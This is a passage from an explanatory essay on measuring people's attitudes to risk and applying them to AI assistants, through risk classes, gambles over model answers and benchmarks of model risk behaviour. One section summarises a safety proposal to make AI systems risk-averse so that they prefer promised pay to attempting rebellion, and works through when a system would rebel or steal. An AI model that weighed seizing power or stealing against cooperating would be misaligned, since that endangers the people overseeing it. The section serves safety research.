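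A second experiment, about investments, produced utility curves for money and for years of life that were similar in shape, although people were more cautious about years of life in the other two kinds of question. Under expected utility theory, that extra caution would have to come from a more sharply bent utility curve, but the trade-off answers suggest that it came from how people treated probabilities. This evidence is only suggestive, because everyone answered the trade-off questions first and the standard gambles last, all the choices were hypothetical, and the analysis of the first experiment left out 13 of the 54 people. Across the two experiments, 16 of 81 people also gave trade-off answers that rose by the same amount each time, so they may have been following an easy rule without thinking about utility.

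The trade-off method separates utility from probability weighting, but a developer still has to decide whether the assistant should act on the weighting. Wakker and Deneffe treat expected utility as the standard for good decisions and the weighting as a distortion to remove. On that view, an assistant best serves a person with utilities of 0, 3 and 4 by attempting the rewrite once the chance of success reaches 75%, even though the person asked for 87%. On Buchak's view, the person's request can be reasonable, so the assistant should wait for 87%.

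The method is also awkward to use on programs or essays. Each answer becomes part of the next question, so mistakes accumulate. Wakker and Deneffe estimate that the ninth value in a series has about three times the error of the first. The researcher also needs finely graded outcomes, which could be sums of money or, for a coding assistant, hours of work saved. However, the method has a practical advantage for such questions because it works without known probabilities. The researcher can replace the coin with an event such as "the old database is still supported", as long as the person's view of its likelihood stays the same throughout.

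### Models fitted to thousands of gambles

Researchers can use a computer to find the rule behind many people's choices, rather than question one person carefully. Bourgin (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, argues that machine learning had struggled to improve on prospect theory because human choices are noisy and datasets were small. The paper introduces a dataset of more than 240,000 judgments on more than 13,000 choices between gambles. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes an earlier prediction competition in which fairly generic machine-learning models beat psychological theories with only 210 pairs of gambles as training data.

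Joshua Peterson, David Bourgin and colleagues took this approach furthest in a paper in *Science* in 2021. They trained a series of neural networks to predict choices between gambles, each with fewer built-in assumptions than the one before:

1. The network learns a utility for each sum of money, and the model averages these utilities using the true probabilities. This is expected utility theory with a free curve.
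2. The network also learns how people weight probabilities, as in prospect theory.
3. The network learns a value for each gamble as a whole, without having to keep sums and probabilities separate.
4. The network sees both gambles at once, so the value of one can depend on the other.

Free versions of the classic theories predicted choices well, but with enough data the fourth kind of model did better. To find out what it had learned, the researchers built a simpler model that switches between two utility curves and two weighting curves depending on the pair of gambles, and it predicted choices nearly as well. More recent models cover a wider range of behaviour. For example, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) cites Peterson and colleagues alongside experiments on memory and on how people value delayed rewards.

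In the fourth model, which predicts choices best, a gamble's value depends on the alternative. There is then no single reward to assign to each outcome, so policy training has nothing to average. A developer could use the first model, which gives such a reward but predicts choices less well, or use the fourth to predict what people would choose in each case, which would also copy their inconsistencies. Either way, the data are about modest sums of money. A model can learn from them how people typically treat a 10% chance, but not how much worse a broken program is than a patch.

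### How answers change with the method

Large datasets average out random mistakes, but they can't correct a bias that the question itself introduces. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* reviews evidence that such biases are common. In an experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people went down a list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, and the line at which they switched to the riskier one indicated their risk attitude. Depending on the conditions, 56% to 81% of people were risk-averse and 6% to 15% were risk-seeking. People were more cautious with real money than in hypothetical choices, and raising the stakes made them more cautious only when the money was real.

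Other changes to the procedure matter too. People are much more risk-averse when selling a lottery than when buying one, and they behave differently when they name a price than when they choose between options. A later review by Holt and Laury found that the method even changes how people rank from most to least cautious, which is harder to manage than a shift that is the same for everyone. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants each user's assistant to match that user.

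People's attitudes to risk also vary between areas of life. A large German survey asked about willingness to take risks in areas such as driving, health, careers and money. Answers for different areas had correlations of around 0.5, and a single underlying trait accounted for about 60% of the variation between people. So people do seem to have a general attitude to risk, but it is a rough guide to what they would want from a coding assistant.

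### Matching users to a few risk classes

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* is the most detailed study of how this applies to AI. It consists of three papers by Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The first paper contrasts two kinds of assistant: a proxy agent, which copies its user's attitude to risk, and an off-the-shelf tool, which has an attitude that its developer has set or tightly limited. The second paper considers what developers owe users and society, and the legal and reputational damage that a reckless assistant could do to developers.

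The third paper asks whether a developer could build a good proxy. A developer could adopt one theory of risk, such as expected utility or prospect theory, and estimate its parameters for each user. Clatterbuck and her co-authors advise against this, because people don't consistently follow any one theory. They expect machine learning without a fixed theory to do better. But it needs data, and they consider three sources:

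- Observed behaviour, which an assistant can imitate. They consider this more valid than hypothetical choices, because it records what people do when the consequences are real.
- People's descriptions of themselves, which a developer can put into an assistant's instructions. They consider general self-reports more reliable than choices between lotteries.
- Choices between hypothetical gambles, from which a developer can fit a reward model. They recommend against relying on these.

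The best evidence for self-reports comes from the same German survey, which had about 22,000 participants. People's ratings of their willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10, predicted how they behaved in experiments with real payoffs. Facts about their lives, such as whether they smoked and how many traffic offences they had committed, also predicted this behaviour. But Holt and Laury's review found little sign that choices in experiments explain people's reports of the risks they take in life.

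The third paper therefore proposes asking users the 0-to-10 question and assigning each to one of five ready-made agents. It illustrates the classes with an assistant that plans international travel.

| Answer | Class | Arrival before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Default | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
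| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

Each agent can later adjust to what its user does in one area without changing how it acts in other areas. For example, an assistant that learns that its user likes tight flight connections would not start making riskier investments.

This arrangement copes fairly well with noisy answers. Someone who says 5 one week and 6 the next stays in the same class, and nobody gets an agent more extreme than the developer intended. But statisticians can also deal with noise without classes, by moving each estimate towards the population average. Suppose that users want a 75% chance of success on average before the assistant attempts a rewrite, and that half of the measured variation between them is noise. A user whose answers suggest 95% should then get about 85%. A better argument for having only five agents is that a developer can test each of them thoroughly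 before release, which would be impossible with a different agent for every user.

The drawback of risk classes is that somebody has to decide in advance what each one means. A user who answers 2 has not said whether the assistant should attempt a rewrite at 80% or at 95%. The third paper suggests that experts could label actions from extremely safe to extremely risky. Alternatively, developers could rank actions by how much average value a person would give up to avoid the risk, or have the most cautious agent judge each action by the worst 5% of its results. Ranking actions by the value given up requires utilities, so the developer would again need to know how much worse a broken program is than a patch. Judging them by their worst results does not require utilities if the agent uses only the 5th percentile, but percentile rules ignore how bad the worst results are. Developers can therefore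 use risk classes in place of a poor measurement of someone's general caution, but they still need to measure what is at stake.

### Choosing a risk attitude instead of copying one

Clients don't usually expect a lawyer or financial adviser to share their attitude to risk. They expect competence, openness about the risks and respect for professional rules. The Rethink Priorities study cites this, and the danger that some users would choose reckless agents, as reasons to prefer off-the-shelf tools. The main counterargument is that exposing people to more risk than they are comfortable with may wrong them, even if the gamble pays off.

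A language model may develop an attitude to risk that nobody chose. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) put certainty-equivalent questions to language models, using an even chance of 20 tokens (units in an imaginary game) or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.1 at 9.29, close to the average payoff of 10. Many recent models seem to average whatever numbers they are given and ignore what the numbers stand for. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, was more cautious and more sensitive to the subject of the gamble, and its certainty equivalent shifted by up to 1.5 tokens depending on how the researchers presented the choices. (The paper's text calls it the most stable model, but the figures show the opposite.) These tests used only even chances, and the researchers warn that answers about lotteries may not predict how a model acts in real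 tasks.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources under their own control, such as money and computing power, in case they have goals that their developers didn't intend. Developers would also pay the systems for their work. A risk-averse system should then prefer a reliable small payment to a risky attempt to seize power.

The recommended utility for wealth of w dollars is

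u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w)

Suppose a system has the exponential utility function that Bell and Raiffa favoured, applied to dollars, and would accept a sure $38 in place of a coin flip between $100 and nothing. Suppose it also believes that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that failure would leave it with nothing. Its utility can never exceed 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5, however much the system could seize. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it $394, cooperating is worth slightly more. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. A system that was risk-neutral in resources would demand nearly everything that a successful rebellion could bring.

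Making a system more risk-averse doesn't always make it safer. A much more risk-averse system would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than wait for a 51% chance of $394. Forethought acknowledges that the scheme also fails once a system is more confident of winning than of being paid, so the scheme is meant for systems that are not yet that powerful.

It is uncertain whether developers can reliably train models to be risk-averse. They can realistically train only on small gambles, while the choices that matter would involve enormous stakes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether caution learned on small gambles carries over to very large ones. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trains models on written descriptions of a risk-averse character. It reports that the training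 made models favour short-sighted rewards more often, and advises against using it as a safety measure until researchers understand this side effect.

A system's caution about its own resources doesn't determine how it should treat its user's program. Suppose the utility above depends only on the system's pay, which is nothing for a broken program, 3 cents for a patch and 4 cents for a working rewrite. The utility curve is almost straight over a few cents, so the system attempts the rewrite when the chance of success is above about 75%. Raising the payment for a patch to 3.6 cents moves that threshold to about 90%, so whoever sets the payments has to know which threshold the user wants.

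### Gambles over a language model's answers

Labelers could answer questions about gambles on the usual comparison screen. The screen would show a request with three finished answers, of which A is the best and C the worst. The labeler would choose between an assistant that always gives answer B and one that gives answer A in 17 cases out of 20 and answer C in the other three. The next question would make A less frequent if they picked the second assistant and more frequent if they picked the first. Five such questions, each halving the remaining range, would locate the labeler's threshold, the frequency of A at which their choice changes, to within about 3 percentage points. If thresholds vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, then 36 people, or 180 answers, would give the average to within about 5 points either way.

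Developers wouldn't have to ask about gambles for every request. They could fit provisional rewards with Bradley-Terry, then use people's responses to some gambles to decide how to transform the reward scale. Suppose the rewards are 0, 3 and 4, and people want a 90% chance of success before taking the gamble. In the exponential family, this corresponds to a k of about 0.5. For three other answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the same k predicts a threshold of 51%, whereas averaging the rewards would give 33%. Asking people about the second set of answers would test whether one value of k is enough.

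Whitfill and Slocum used prices to compare the value of improvements to different requests. A similar question could make this comparison without assuming that value is linear in money. Suppose the assistant will receive only one request, either a medical question or a letter to proofread, and the developer can improve its answer to just one of them. If a labeler is indifferent between the two improvements when the chance of the medical question is 1%, then under expected utility the medical improvement is worth 99 times as much as the proofreading improvement.

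Probability weighting would affect all these answers, since they come from standard gambles. If the labeler treats the 1% chance as if it were 5%, and the 99% chance as if it were 91%, the medical improvement is really worth only about 18 times as much. Using moderate probabilities and describing the odds as cases out of 20 would both reduce this distortion. A few trade-off questions about hours of work saved could help estimate how much remains.

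Whitfill and Slocum propose gambles over responses as future work. The closest experiments each lack something essential. In the tunnel experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, people knew the odds, but the researchers had fixed the value of every outcome in advance. Mikaelson and colleagues varied the sure outcome until the choice reversed, but their subjects were language models rather than people. Peterson and colleagues based their models on data from people choosing freely between gambles, but the prizes were money.
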